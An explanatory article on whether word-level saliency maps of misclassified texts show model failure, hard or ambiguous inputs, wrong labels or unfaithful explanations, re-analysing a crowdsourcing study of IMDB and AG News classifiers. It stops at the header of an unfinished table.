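# Whether saliency explanations of misclassified texts show model failure or hard inputs

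## What does it mean to explain a wrong prediction?

A saliency explanation gives each word of a text a score for how much it contributed to a model's output. Developers use these scores to inspect text classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into fixed classes. For example, a classifier might sort film reviews into positive and negative, or medical abstracts into groups of diseases. The software either colours the words by score or prints only the k highest-scoring words, called the top-k words, where k is a number such as 5 or 20.

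People are most eager to consult saliency scores when a classifier has made a mistake. The highlighted words then often look like bad reasons for the prediction. The model may have relied on the wrong words, but it's also possible that the text is hard for anyone to classify, the label in the dataset is mistaken, or the scores misrepresent what the model did. Each problem needs a different fix, and nobody can tell which one applies from the highlighted words alone.

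### From words to class scores

A classifier splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. Layers of arithmetic then mix these lists, so "flat" gets different numbers after "script" than after "screen". A final layer turns the result into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into shares that add up to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers. With a logit of 2.0 for positive and 0.5 for negative, the positive class gets a share of 82 percent. The classifier predicts the class with the largest share.

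In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) built classifiers of this kind to test saliency methods on people. They added one linear layer to BERT-base, a 2018 Google language model that is small by 2026 standards, and trained it on film reviews and on news items.

To test a classifier, developers compare the predicted label with the gold label, the class that the dataset records as correct. If they differ, the text counts as misclassified. The gold label is someone's judgement, or is derived from one, and it can be wrong too.

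### How a saliency method assigns credit

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution as splitting a prediction into a contribution from each part of the input, measured against a baseline input that represents the absence of signal. Most methods also need a target class, the class whose score they explain. For a misclassified text, this could be either the predicted class or the gold class.

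Attention weights are the easiest scores to obtain. Each attention layer in BERT and similar models computes how much every token should draw on each of the others, and Lu and colleagues averaged these weights in two ways, over all layers and over the last layer only. The calculation doesn't involve a target class, so the scores highlight the same words whichever class is being explained. Sundararajan and colleagues add, about an older type of network with attention, that a word can also influence the output by other routes, so the weights give an incomplete picture.

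Vanilla gradient measures how much the class score would change if a word's embedding changed very slightly. Input times gradient multiplies that sensitivity by the embedding, which takes the sign and size of the input into account. Both give misleading results where the score has levelled off. For example, if a function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, its gradient at x = 2 is zero, so both methods give x no credit even though x caused the entire rise.

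Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here F is the score of the target class, x the input, x′ the baseline, i one of the numbers in the input, and α the position along the line. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so x gets a credit of 1, the full rise in the score. In general, the credits add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, a property called completeness. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline. It corresponds to no real text, but they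 argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so zero can reasonably represent the absence of important content.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents a similar method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity on the text with its activity on a reference input and propagates the differences back to the words in a single pass. LIME, presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It deletes random words, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results, counting versions closer to the original text more heavily. The linear model's weights are the words' scores.

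The methods often disagree, so a developer who looks at one map sees only one of several possible answers. On 100 film reviews, Lu and colleagues compared the 40 words that each method ranked highest. Input times gradient and DeepLIFT shared 87 percent of their words, while LIME shared less than 30 percent with any other method. Some of this disagreement is expected, because local sensitivity and contribution measured from a baseline are different quantities.

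### One review, four possible causes

Consider an invented film review:

> The cast is superb and the photography gorgeous. The script is flat, though, and I looked at my watch twice.

A film review has a negative gold label, but a classifier calls it positive, and a saliency method returns "superb", "gorgeous" and "cast" as the top three words. Someone who knows the gold label would consider these poor choices, because the first two praise the film and "cast" expresses no opinion.

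The text may be ambiguous. The review contains two compliments, a complaint and a sign of boredom, and perhaps six in ten people who read it in full would call it negative. Anyone who picks three words from it will leave out something that other readers consider decisive. The problem is then the task, which requires one of two classes for an opinion that falls between them.

The gold label may also be wrong. Perhaps the reviewer gave the film seven stars out of ten and a data error changed this to "negative". In that case "superb" and "gorgeous" are the words that should have counted, and the model made no mistake.

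Suppose instead that careful readers agree that a flat script and two glances at the watch make the review negative. The text then contains the evidence for the gold label, and the model failed to use it correctly. Only this case is a model failure in the proper sense. The model may have given "flat" too little weight, or it may have learnt to treat "watch" as praise from phrases such as "worth a watch".

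Finally, the explanation may misreport the model. Suppose "twice" pushed the prediction to positive, because in the training reviews the word mostly came from people who had happily seen a film twice. If the positive score had already levelled off, a plain gradient would give "twice" almost no weight, and the word would drop out of the top three. LIME can also misreport the model. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that where a model is strongly non-linear even close to the text in question, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the fitting procedure adds uncertainty to the scores.

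Two of these causes can easily hold at once, since a weak model is also likely to misclassify a mixed review. Sundararajan and colleagues had a similar problem when they looked for a way to test attribution methods. Every experiment they could think of failed to separate the side effects of altering the input from faults in the model and faults in the method, so they turned to axioms instead. Axioms can rule out some bad methods, but they don't help decide whether a review was hard or its label wrong.

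### Plausible and faithful

An explanation's plausibility is how well it agrees with what people regard as good reasons, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used. The difference matters a great deal when the prediction is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against conflating the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that situation.

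If "twice" really did cause the model to misclassify the review, an explanation that ranks "twice" highest is faithful. It is also implausible, because nobody would offer "twice" as a reason to call the film good or bad. An explanation that ranks "superb" and "gorgeous" highest looks far more sensible, so a developer who chose between saliency methods by how reasonable their output looked would choose the one that hides the bug.

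When a text is misclassified, the highlighted words can be judged as reasons for either the predicted label or the correct one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing as support for the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. By this standard, "superb" and "gorgeous" are plausible, even though they don't match the human rationale for the gold label. That rationale consists of the words people would mark as reasons to call the review negative, here "flat" and "looked at my watch".

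Something like the "twice" case has happened with real data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94 percent accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME then picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. This count was needed to confirm that the strange explanation had exposed a real fault.

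Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not test faithfulness with gold labels, because a method ought to explain wrong predictions just as it explains correct ones. Nor should they rely on people's opinions of an explanation, because people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would need no explanation. They imagine a system that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the odd-looking output would make them suspicious, but the marks would have nothing to do with how the model works. So if a method's highlights look worse on misclassified texts, that alone is not evidence that the highlights are accurate.

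Faithfulness is hard to measure directly because nobody can observe a model's reasoning and compare the explanation with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls this an open validation problem. The available tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model. Users are even less able to judge faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided the difficulty by simulating a classifier of time series, so that they knew which stretch of each curve decided the outcome. They asked 200 people to predict the classifier's decisions from highlighted stretches. People did worse when the highlight overlapped the true stretch by 70 or 55 percent than when it matched fully, but the comparison between 85 percent and a full match was inconclusive. Even with perfect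 highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance. The study used curves so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Readers of film reviews always can, which probably makes a plausible but false explanation harder to catch.

### What to repair

The four causes call for different responses from a developer. If the model gave too little weight to "flat", it needs a different design or more training examples in which one blunt complaint outweighs some praise. If the label is wrong, someone should correct it, because further training on the review with the wrong label would lead the model to associate "superb" with negative reviews. An ambiguous review may need neither response, though the developer could add a class for mixed opinions or pass such texts to a person. If the explanation is wrong, it is sensible to try a second explanation method before changing the model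 or the data.

Published error analyses do not always make this diagnosis first. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model of about 400 million parameters sorted medical abstracts into five classes: tumours, digestive diseases, nervous diseases, cardiovascular diseases and "general pathological conditions". The model had no training on these classes. It received five written descriptions of each class and estimated how strongly each abstract implied them. With 1,000 abstracts per class, it correctly identified between 74.5 and 85.7 percent of the abstracts in each of the four specific classes, but 6 percent of those in the general class.

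To find out why, they took five of the roughly 940 misclassified general abstracts and computed SHAP scores for the predicted class. SHAP scores each word by its average effect over many combinations of the other words. From these maps they derived three "systemic failure mechanisms": a single loaded term dominates the prediction, vocabulary shared with a specific disease group shifts the prediction to that group, or the credit is scattered across words such as "it".

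One of the five is clearly a model error, since the abstract is about streptococcal sore throat and its treatment with penicillin, and the model classified it under tumours. The map suggests that the model relied on "it" and "diagnose", but this is less certain. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues used only SHAP on the errors, and when they ran five methods on a correctly classified general abstract, no word appeared in all five top-20 lists.

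In another, quite different case, the abstract describes how cells infected with the papillomavirus HPV-18 turn malignant, and links tumour progression to unstable chromosomes. The top words were "malignancy", "tumor" and "carcinoma", and the model chose tumours. Many readers would agree with the model, and Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues write at one point that it "identifies the correct label", although their tables list the case as an error. A third abstract reports on the safety of outpatient lung biopsies, and the word "biopsy" alone pushed the model towards tumours. Doctors often take lung biopsies to find out whether a growth is cancerous, so the word is not an arbitrary cue, although the researchers see no cancer context in the abstract.

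The history of the corpus adds to the doubt. According to *Evaluating Unsupervised Text Classification* (2022), which introduced the corpus in its present form, the original annotations were numbers, and the descriptive class names came later. The 2026 experiment then described the general class to the model as, among other things, a problem "without a clearly dominant organ system". That description fits a study of lung biopsies poorly, so a model that follows it and misses the gold label may still have interpreted the abstract correctly. A single label can also be too restrictive for these texts. *MarginSel* (2025) notes in its prompt for the same corpus that an abstract can discuss several topics, and requests every label that applies.

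Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues acknowledge that the general class overlaps with the others, and that five cases are too few to establish how common each pattern is. They do not report rechecking the gold labels or having people classify the abstracts from the full text. Their main advice is to prefer specific disease classes to broad ones, and to split the general class further or send its abstracts to a human reviewer. These steps would address the ambiguous label without changing the model.

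## What happened when people saw only the top words of misclassified texts?

Five saliency maps of misclassified abstracts could not show whether the abstracts were hard to classify, because nobody asked people to classify them. Lu and colleagues showed crowd workers only the top-k words of a film review or news item and asked which class the text belonged to. Other workers saw the same number of words from the same text, picked at random. The model has no influence on the random choice, so people's accuracy with random words gives some idea of how easy the text is.

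### A guessing game with pictures

The method came from research on images. In *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021) adapted an online game called Peek-a-boom, in which one player uncovers small areas of a picture and the other guesses what it shows. Both players earn more points for an early correct guess, so the first player tries to uncover the most informative areas. In the experiment, a saliency method replaced the first player. Workers first saw the 5 percent of pixels that the method scored highest, and the software uncovered more whenever they guessed wrongly or chose "I don't know".

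About 3,200 workers viewed photographs of food and animals. The saliency scores explained predictions by ResNet50, an image classifier published in 2016. The researchers plotted accuracy against the share of the picture shown and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means that people recognised the object from less of the picture. Grad-CAM, a method that tends to highlight connected regions, scored 0.64 on food and 0.75 on animals. Random pixels scored 0.33 and 0.35, and the other three methods scored in between.

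An automated test gave a very different ranking. When the researchers deleted the top pixels and ran the classifier again, Grad-CAM did worse than choosing pixels at random on the food photographs. So the pixels that help people recognise a dish are not always the ones whose removal most reduces the classifier's accuracy.

### The same game with words

For the text version, Lu and colleagues drew 100 film reviews from IMDB, labelled positive or negative, and 100 news items from AG News, labelled World, Sports, Business or Science. Each sample had equal numbers from each class, and the BERT-base classifiers had classified all 200 texts correctly. The researchers scored the words with seven methods: attention averaged over all layers, attention from the last layer, vanilla gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME. They used random scores as an eighth condition.

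Each task showed a worker the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words of a text. With 100 texts, eight conditions and five word counts, there were 4,000 tasks per dataset. Five workers did each task and each worker did 100 tasks, so the two datasets required 400 workers. No worker saw the same text twice, because someone who remembered a longer version could have unintentionally used it to answer. In the image game, by contrast, the same person watched a picture fill in.

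The words appeared in their original order, with a dot for every hidden word. The example in the instructions was a headline about an attack in Gaza, with only "Attack", "Kills" and "Says" visible among rows of dots. The instructions explained that the first two words suggest World news. Workers could choose one of the classes or "I don't know".

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018), an earlier crowdsourcing study, also used a random baseline, but it showed people the whole text with highlights and asked them to guess the model's output, even when that output was wrong. Lu and colleagues showed only the selected words and counted only the gold label as correct.

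The workers came from Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing platform, and read English texts with instructions in Japanese. They could look up single words in a translation tool. The researchers removed anyone who finished the 100 tasks in under two minutes or was obviously careless, such as by answering "I don't know" every time. As a check, members of the lab repeated 100 tasks from each dataset, and their results matched the crowd's on 86 percent of the IMDB tasks and 93 percent of the AG News tasks.

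Evaluations of saliency methods usually include only texts that the model classified correctly, because the methods tend to do poorly on misclassified ones. Lu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 100 randomly chosen misclassified texts from each dataset and 400 more workers.

### How five votes become a score

A text counts as recognised if the gold label gets strictly more votes than any other answer:

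$$A = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n_c > n_x \text{ for every answer } x \neq c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here c is the gold label, n is the number of votes for an answer, and x is any other class or "I don't know".

Suppose five workers see the top words of a negative review. Two choose "negative", two choose "I don't know" and one chooses "positive". The gold label, "negative", ties with "I don't know", so the review scores 0, although only one worker picked the wrong class. If one of the undecided workers had chosen "negative", the review would have scored 1.

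The rule is stricter for IMDB than for AG News. IMDB workers have three possible answers, so if only two of the five votes go to the gold label, another answer gets at least two as well. Recognition therefore takes three votes. AG News workers have five possible answers, so two votes for Business are enough if World, Science and "I don't know" get one each.

The accuracy of a method at a given word count is the share of the 100 texts that score 1. For the correctly classified texts, Lu and colleagues also combined the five accuracies into one overall score, giving more weight to the word counts at which people generally did worse. On IMDB, the accuracy at 5 words has a weight of about 0.24 and the accuracy at 40 words about 0.18. They did not calculate overall scores for the misclassified texts.

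When the model was wrong, a score of 0 can mean very different things. Four workers may have confidently chosen the predicted label, in which case the top words did explain why someone might make that mistake. Or four workers may have chosen "I don't know" because the words were "about", "for" and "the". The published tables combine these two outcomes, but Lu and colleagues released the data for individual texts, so others should be able to investigate.

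### The results

The table gives the percentage of texts that people recognised for the random baseline and four of the seven methods. In each cell, the first number is for correctly classified texts and the second for misclassified ones.

| Dataset | Words chosen by | 5 words | 10 words | 20 words | 30 words | 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Random choice | 25 / 19 | 42 / 45 | 41 / 43 | 55 / 49 | 54 / 38 |
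| IMDB | Integrated gradients | 74 / 21 | 81 / 44 | 87 / 31 | 80 / 38 | 87 / 30 |
| IMDB | All-layer attention | 66 / 15 | 74 / 25 | 81 / 41 | 87 / 35 | 84 / 38 |
| IMDB | Vanilla gradient | 75 / 33 | 81 / 39 | 73 / 37 | 80 / 31 | 85 / 50 |
| IMDB | LIME | 30 / 14 | 28 / 33 | 47 / 36 | 48 / 35 | 44 / 34 |
| AG News | Random choice | 46 / 15 | 57 / 20 | 70 / 26 | 77 / 23 | 73 / 24 |
| AG News | Integrated gradients | 79 / 50 | 81 / 40 | 87 / 37 | 79 / 34 | 80 / 26 |
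| AG News | All-layer attention | 73 / 24 | 73 / 22 | 77 / 16 | 79 / 30 | 80 / 26 |
| AG News | Vanilla gradient | 65 / 29 | 72 / 21 | 69 / 23 | 80 / 25 | 77 / 23 |
| AG News | LIME | 33 / 18 | 61 / 22 | 69 / 23 | 82 / 25 | 75 / 24 |

On the correctly classified texts, integrated gradients did best on both datasets, with overall scores of 82.3 on IMDB and 82.0 on AG News, compared with 42.9 and 64.1 for random words. All-layer attention and vanilla gradient also did well. With five words from any of these three methods, people recognised between 65 and 79 percent of the texts.

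LIME did slightly worse than random words on both datasets. For one negative review, LIME's top five words were "sense", "woman", "for", "about" and "couple", while five of the seven methods picked "dull". Lu and colleagues suspect that LIME, DeepLIFT and input times gradient did poorly because the software calculated scores for embeddings rather than whole words. This can't be the full explanation, since vanilla gradient and integrated gradients work on embeddings too.

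The good methods lost most of their advantage when the model was wrong. On IMDB, people recognised 74 percent of the correctly classified reviews from the top five words of integrated gradients, but only 21 percent of the misclassified ones. For all-layer attention, the figure fell from 66 to 15 percent. Random words did better than all seven methods at both 10 and 30 words.

The exception is integrated gradients on AG News. When people saw its top five words, they identified the correct class for 50 percent of the misclassified items, against 15 percent for five random words and 29 percent for vanilla gradient, the next best method. This lead shrank as people saw more words, and at 40 words it was 26 percent against 24.

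The news items in this dataset are short, which helps to explain why the methods converge. The four complete examples in the workers' instructions run from about 20 to just over 40 words, so the 40-word condition would show all or nearly all of each one. With 40 words, people recognised 73 to 81 percent of the correctly classified items, depending on which method had ranked the words, but only 21 to 26 percent of the misclassified ones. If the misclassified items were about as long as the examples, people saw almost all the text the model was given and still failed to recognise most of them.

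One example in the instructions suggests a reason. It reports that Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian software exporter, would list its shares on the Bombay Stock Exchange after a successful share offer. The instructions label it Science, a class that includes technology, although they define Business as news about finance, the economy and business. Anyone who saw "stock", "share" and "Exchange" would probably choose Business, and it's hard to call that a mistake.

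### When more words make people do worse

Workers sometimes recognised a text from a few words but failed to when they saw more, which Lu and colleagues call a Flip. In their example, a negative film review with words ranked by integrated gradients, workers recognised the text from 5 and 10 words but not from 20, 30 or 40. The researchers think the visible words "well" and "movie" probably misled them.

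Flips were common on IMDB even though the model had classified these reviews correctly. Of 100 reviews, 18 flipped with all-layer attention, 28 with integrated gradients, 42 with random words and 54 with LIME. On AG News, the counts were lower for integrated gradients (15), random words (19) and LIME (23), but slightly higher for all-layer attention (20). The researchers suggest that single words affect the apparent sentiment of a review more than they affect the topic of a news item.

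The researchers also count the texts for which showing more words helped, such as 20 reviews for integrated gradients and 46 for random words. These counts are too high because they include texts that nobody recognised at any length. The researchers started with all 100 texts and subtracted only the ones that flipped and the ones that workers recognised at every word count.

Lu and colleagues contrast texts with images, where someone who can recognise a cat from a tenth of the pixels will almost always recognise it from a fifth. They allow for exceptions, such as a picture of both a cat and a dog in a task that demands one answer. A mixed review has the same problem, because each new word can be evidence for the other class. They conclude that the words themselves cause Flips, not the saliency method, and point out that some texts flipped with many methods while more than 30 of the AG News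 items flipped with none.

Some of these Flips are probably noise, though. Different people saw the 5-word and the 40-word versions, and each result depends on only five votes. If every worker had a 60 percent chance of choosing a review's gold label, however many words were visible, five workers would recognise it by majority vote 68 percent of the time. Over five independent rounds of voting, the review would flip with a probability of about 73 percent. Texts that leave people unsure would also tend to flip with several methods at once. The highest Flip counts on IMDB come from methods with accuracies around 50 percent, where chance has the most influence.

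The published Flip counts cover only the correctly classified texts. For the misclassified ones, Lu and colleagues suggest that accuracy may fall as the excerpt grows because it contains more ambiguous words. The drop in accuracy for integrated gradients on AG News, from 50 to 26 percent, fits this account. This drop is harder to dismiss as voting noise because accuracy is averaged over 100 texts and falls at every step.

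### Two reasons for the errors

Accuracy with random words fell on misclassified texts, so Lu and colleagues infer that these texts are more ambiguous and harder to classify "regardless of the model". Accuracy with salient words fell too, so they also infer that the model failed to give weight to the words that would have led to the correct prediction.

The first conclusion is well supported on AG News, where accuracy was much lower with random words at all five word counts. The support is weaker on IMDB, where accuracy with random words was slightly higher for the misclassified reviews at 10 and 20 words.

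The second conclusion requires more assumptions. If a text is ambiguous, its most important words will also be ambiguous, and people who see only those words will do badly even if the model weighed every word sensibly. We would therefore expect difficult texts alone to lower people's accuracy with salient words. A fall in accuracy shows that the model also missed something only if it is larger than the difficulty of the texts can explain.

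The inference also depends on the saliency scores being faithful. Lu and colleagues say that the methods "properly present the issue of misclassifications" and describe them as effective on these texts. But they had already treated high human accuracy on correctly classified texts as a sign of a good method. If low accuracy on misclassified texts is also a sign of a good method, then a method that returned nonsense for every error would pass that second test. For example, people's 18 percent accuracy with LIME on misclassified news items is weak evidence of what BERT-base had overlooked, because people also did poorly with LIME's top five words on correctly classified items.

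LIME may have correctly picked out words that the classifier relied on but that people find meaningless. Lu and colleagues compare their ranking with results from earlier studies, including two measures that test the model rather than people. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence drops when the top words are deleted, and sufficiency measures how far it drops when only the top words remain. LIME came first on both measures for BERT-base and IMDB, but last in the test with crowd workers. The earlier studies used different settings, so the results are not directly comparable.

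The researchers suggest that integrated gradients performed strongly on AG News because its completeness property may bring out important words that the model has the potential to learn. This explanation is speculative because completeness fixes the sum of the scores, not the ranking of the words. DeepLIFT's scores add up in a similar way, yet its top five words reached only 28 percent. The result may also depend on whether the software explained the predicted class or the gold class, which the paper does not specify.

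### Limits of the experiment

All the numbers come from BERT-base classifiers on two datasets. Lu and colleagues say that one model is enough for their main aim, which was to show that human and automated evaluations can disagree. That is fair, but the claim about why models make mistakes is more general and would need several models. The evidence that the texts themselves are difficult would be stronger if very different classifiers misclassified the same ones.

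Each percentage is based on 100 texts, so an accuracy near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The gap between 50 and 15 percent on AG News is large by comparison, but a difference of 5 points could easily be chance. The paper calls several differences significant but does not name a statistical test.

Lu and colleagues balanced the classes among the correctly classified texts. For the misclassified ones, they say only that they chose 100 at random from each dataset. Class balance matters because people may have a default answer when they can't judge from the visible words. If workers tend to call a bland set of words positive, for instance, they will do worse on a sample made up mostly of negative reviews, and the random baseline will fall even if the reviews are no harder to read. On AG News, errors could be concentrated in Business and Science, and an item like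 the one about Tata's shares could belong to either.

The two groups of texts also went to different groups of workers, and the paper reports the check by lab members only for the first experiment. No group of workers read the full texts. On IMDB in particular, the classifier could process up to 256 tokens of a review, so the 40 words that workers saw left out much of the evidence. The study therefore can't establish how many of the misclassified reviews a careful reader would have got right.

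Researchers have since moved on to much larger models, whose errors are harder to locate. A language model answers a question with a string of tokens, and no dataset records which token is wrong. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which analyses failures of large language models on realistic benchmarks, has four language models each propose the token where the answer went wrong, such as "Lyon" in an answer about the capital of France. Human annotators then check the cases in which at least two of the four propose the same token. Their approval supports the choice of token to explain, but it doesn't measure how hard the question was.

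## How much of the drop does the random baseline explain?

Lu and colleagues attribute the errors both to difficult texts and to the model overlooking the right words, but they do not estimate how much each contributed. Their tables allow a rough estimate. If accuracy with random words falls on misclassified texts, difficulty could explain an equal fall with salient words, and only any further fall would need another explanation. The averages, differences and error margins below are calculated from the published percentages and do not appear in the paper.

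### Subtracting the random baseline

A method's advantage over random is people's accuracy with its top words minus their accuracy with the same number of random words. The total drop in a method's accuracy then splits into two parts:

$$S_c - S_m = (R_c - R_m) + \big[(S_c - R_c) - (S_m - R_m)\big]$$

S is accuracy with salient words, R is accuracy with random words, and the subscripts c and m stand for correctly classified and misclassified texts. The first part is the drop in accuracy with random words. The part in square brackets is how much smaller the method's advantage over random words is on misclassified texts. The equation is always true, but reading the first part as input difficulty and the second as model failure requires an assumption.

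The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over the five word counts, and drops in percentage points. Rounding explains small discrepancies.

| Dataset | Words chosen by | Correctly classified | Misclassified | Drop | Drop beyond random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Random choice | 43.4 | 38.8 | 4.6 | – |
| IMDB | Seven methods, mean | 64.5 | 32.9 | 31.5 | 26.9 |
| IMDB | Integrated gradients | 81.8 | 32.8 | 49.0 | 44.4 |
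| AG News | Random choice | 64.6 | 21.6 | 43.0 | – |
| AG News | Seven methods, mean | 72.4 | 25.8 | 46.6 | 3.6 |
| AG News | Integrated gradients | 81.2 | 37.4 | 43.8 | 0.8 |

On IMDB, people's accuracy fell by 31.5 points with the seven methods and by 4.6 points with random words, about 15 percent as much. On AG News, it fell by 46.6 points with the seven methods and by 43.0 with random words, or 92 percent as much. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the film reviews BERT-base misclassified were barely harder than the others, so model failure would have to explain most of the drop on IMDB. They also suggest that the misclassified news items were so much harder that model failure explains little of the drop on AG News.

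The contrast is even sharper for integrated gradients, the most successful method. On IMDB, its advantage over random fell from 38.4 points when the model was right to minus 6.0 when it was wrong, so people did slightly worse with its words than with random ones. On AG News, its advantage fell only from 16.6 points to 15.8. The other six methods had a much smaller average advantage on AG News, which fell from 6.3 points to 2.2.

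So the two reasons Lu and colleagues give for misclassification don't seem to apply equally to both datasets. But the subtraction of the random baseline needs checking before anyone concludes that BERT-base failed on the reviews, while the news texts were just hard to classify.

### How precise are these figures?

Each published percentage comes from 100 texts that score either 0 or 1. Its standard error, the typical distance between the observed percentage and the one that an unlimited supply of similar texts would give, is

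$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the accuracy and n the number of texts. With 100 texts this is 5 points at an accuracy of 50 percent and 4.3 points at 25 percent. The correctly classified and misclassified texts are independent samples, so the standard error of a difference between them is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or about 7 points near 50 percent. A 95 percent margin is roughly twice that, 14 points either way.

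Averaging over five word counts improves the precision, but not as much as 500 separate texts would, because the same 100 texts appear at every count. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) discusses a similar problem in tests of language models, where several questions may concern the same passage. It recommends standard errors that allow for such groups, which in one real example were three times the naive ones. The published tables don't show how consistent each text's five results were. The average drop for random words on IMDB would have a margin of error of about 6 points if the five results were unrelated, and about 14 if they always agreed. The measured drop of 4.6 points is therefore compatible with no drop or with one of 10 points. The 43-point drop on AG News is too large to be due to chance, since its margin is at most 12 points.

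Salient and random words came from the same texts, so comparing them text by text should reduce the margin of error. Miller advises this kind of comparison when two systems answer the same questions, because the standard error of the difference shrinks if the same questions are hard for both. Anyone could make the comparison with the data for individual texts that Lu and colleagues released. Without that comparison, the change in the advantage of integrated gradients on AG News has a margin of roughly 8 to 17 points, so the estimated change of 0.8 points doesn't rule out a moderate amount of model failure. On IMDB, the change of 44.4 points is far outside any plausible margin, but the final value of minus 6.0 is not clearly below zero. The salient words may therefore have been about as uninformative as random ones without being misleading.

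These margins may still be slightly too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that standard 95 percent intervals from 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100 percent. People scored 15 percent with five random words on misclassified news items. The Wilson interval for that score is 9 to 23 percent, compared with 8 to 22 percent from the standard formula. The dependence between answers matters more here than this correction, because each worker did 100 tasks and one person's habits could influence many of the results.

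### What guessing would score

The "I don't know" option and the strict voting rule both change the score that people would get by guessing, so chance isn't simply 50 percent for the two review classes or 25 percent for the four news classes. If chance were 50 percent for reviews, the random baseline on IMDB would be below chance even for correctly classified reviews.

Suppose five workers pick at random from the three possible answers for a review. The gold label needs at least three votes, which happens with a probability of

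$$\binom{5}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + \binom{5}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^4\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right) + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^5 = \tfrac{51}{243} \approx 0.21$$

Random answers would score 21 percent on IMDB. AG News has five possible answers, and the gold label would get three or more votes 5.8 percent of the time. It could also win with two votes if the other three went to three different answers, which adds 7.7 percent, for a total of 13.5 percent. Even if nobody chose "I don't know", random answers on AG News would score 16 percent rather than 25 percent, because ties count as failures.

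Real workers don't guess like this, and their habits can raise or lower the score. If they chose "I don't know" half the time and otherwise guessed among the classes, they would score about 10 percent on IMDB and 4 percent on AG News. If they always chose "I don't know", they would score zero. But if they understood none of the reviews and called them all positive, they would score 50 percent on a sample split evenly between positive and negative reviews.

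The published percentages therefore have no single chance level. People scored 21 percent on misclassified reviews when shown the top five words from integrated gradients. Uniform guessing would produce that score, but a mixture of clear cases and "I don't know" answers could equally produce it. The distinction matters when subtracting the random baseline's drop, because a baseline already close to the guessing score can fall only slightly when the texts get harder.

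### Why the baseline was insensitive on IMDB

Economists use the same subtraction, called difference-in-differences, to estimate a policy's effect. They compare the change in a group the policy affected with the change in a group it didn't. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of the method, explains that confounding factors must have a constant additive effect on the average outcome. Here the confounding factor is difficulty, so it would have to lower people's scores by the same number of points whether they saw random words or salient ones.

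It is doubtful that the random baseline explains much of the drop for film reviews, because they are long. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 234 words for an IMDB review and 38 for an AG News item. Five words are about 2 percent of an average review and 13 percent of an average news item.

News items and reviews can also differ in the share of their words that indicate the class. Le Bail and colleagues print a news item of about 36 words in which Lithuania beats the United States at Olympic basketball. Around nine of those words, such as "NBA", "basketball" and "Olympic", clearly indicate sport, so five words picked at random would include at least one of them 79 percent of the time. In a hypothetical review of 234 words, six words express a clear opinion and the rest describe the plot and the cast. Five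 random words would include at least one of those six only 12 percent of the time, and 40 random words would miss all six about a third of the time.

With five random words, people recognised 25 percent of the correctly classified reviews, close to the 21 percent expected from uniform guessing. This is a floor effect. If random words contain almost no evidence in an easy review, they can't contain much less in a hard one, so accuracy barely drops. Accuracy with salient words starts far higher, so it can drop much more.

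If this explanation is right, people's performance with the random baseline on IMDB should depend more on difficulty when they see more words. The next table shows the drop, in percentage points, from correctly classified to misclassified texts at each word count. A negative number means people did better on the misclassified texts.

| Words shown | IMDB, random words | IMDB, mean of seven methods | AG News, random words | AG News, mean of seven methods |
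|---|---|---|---|---|
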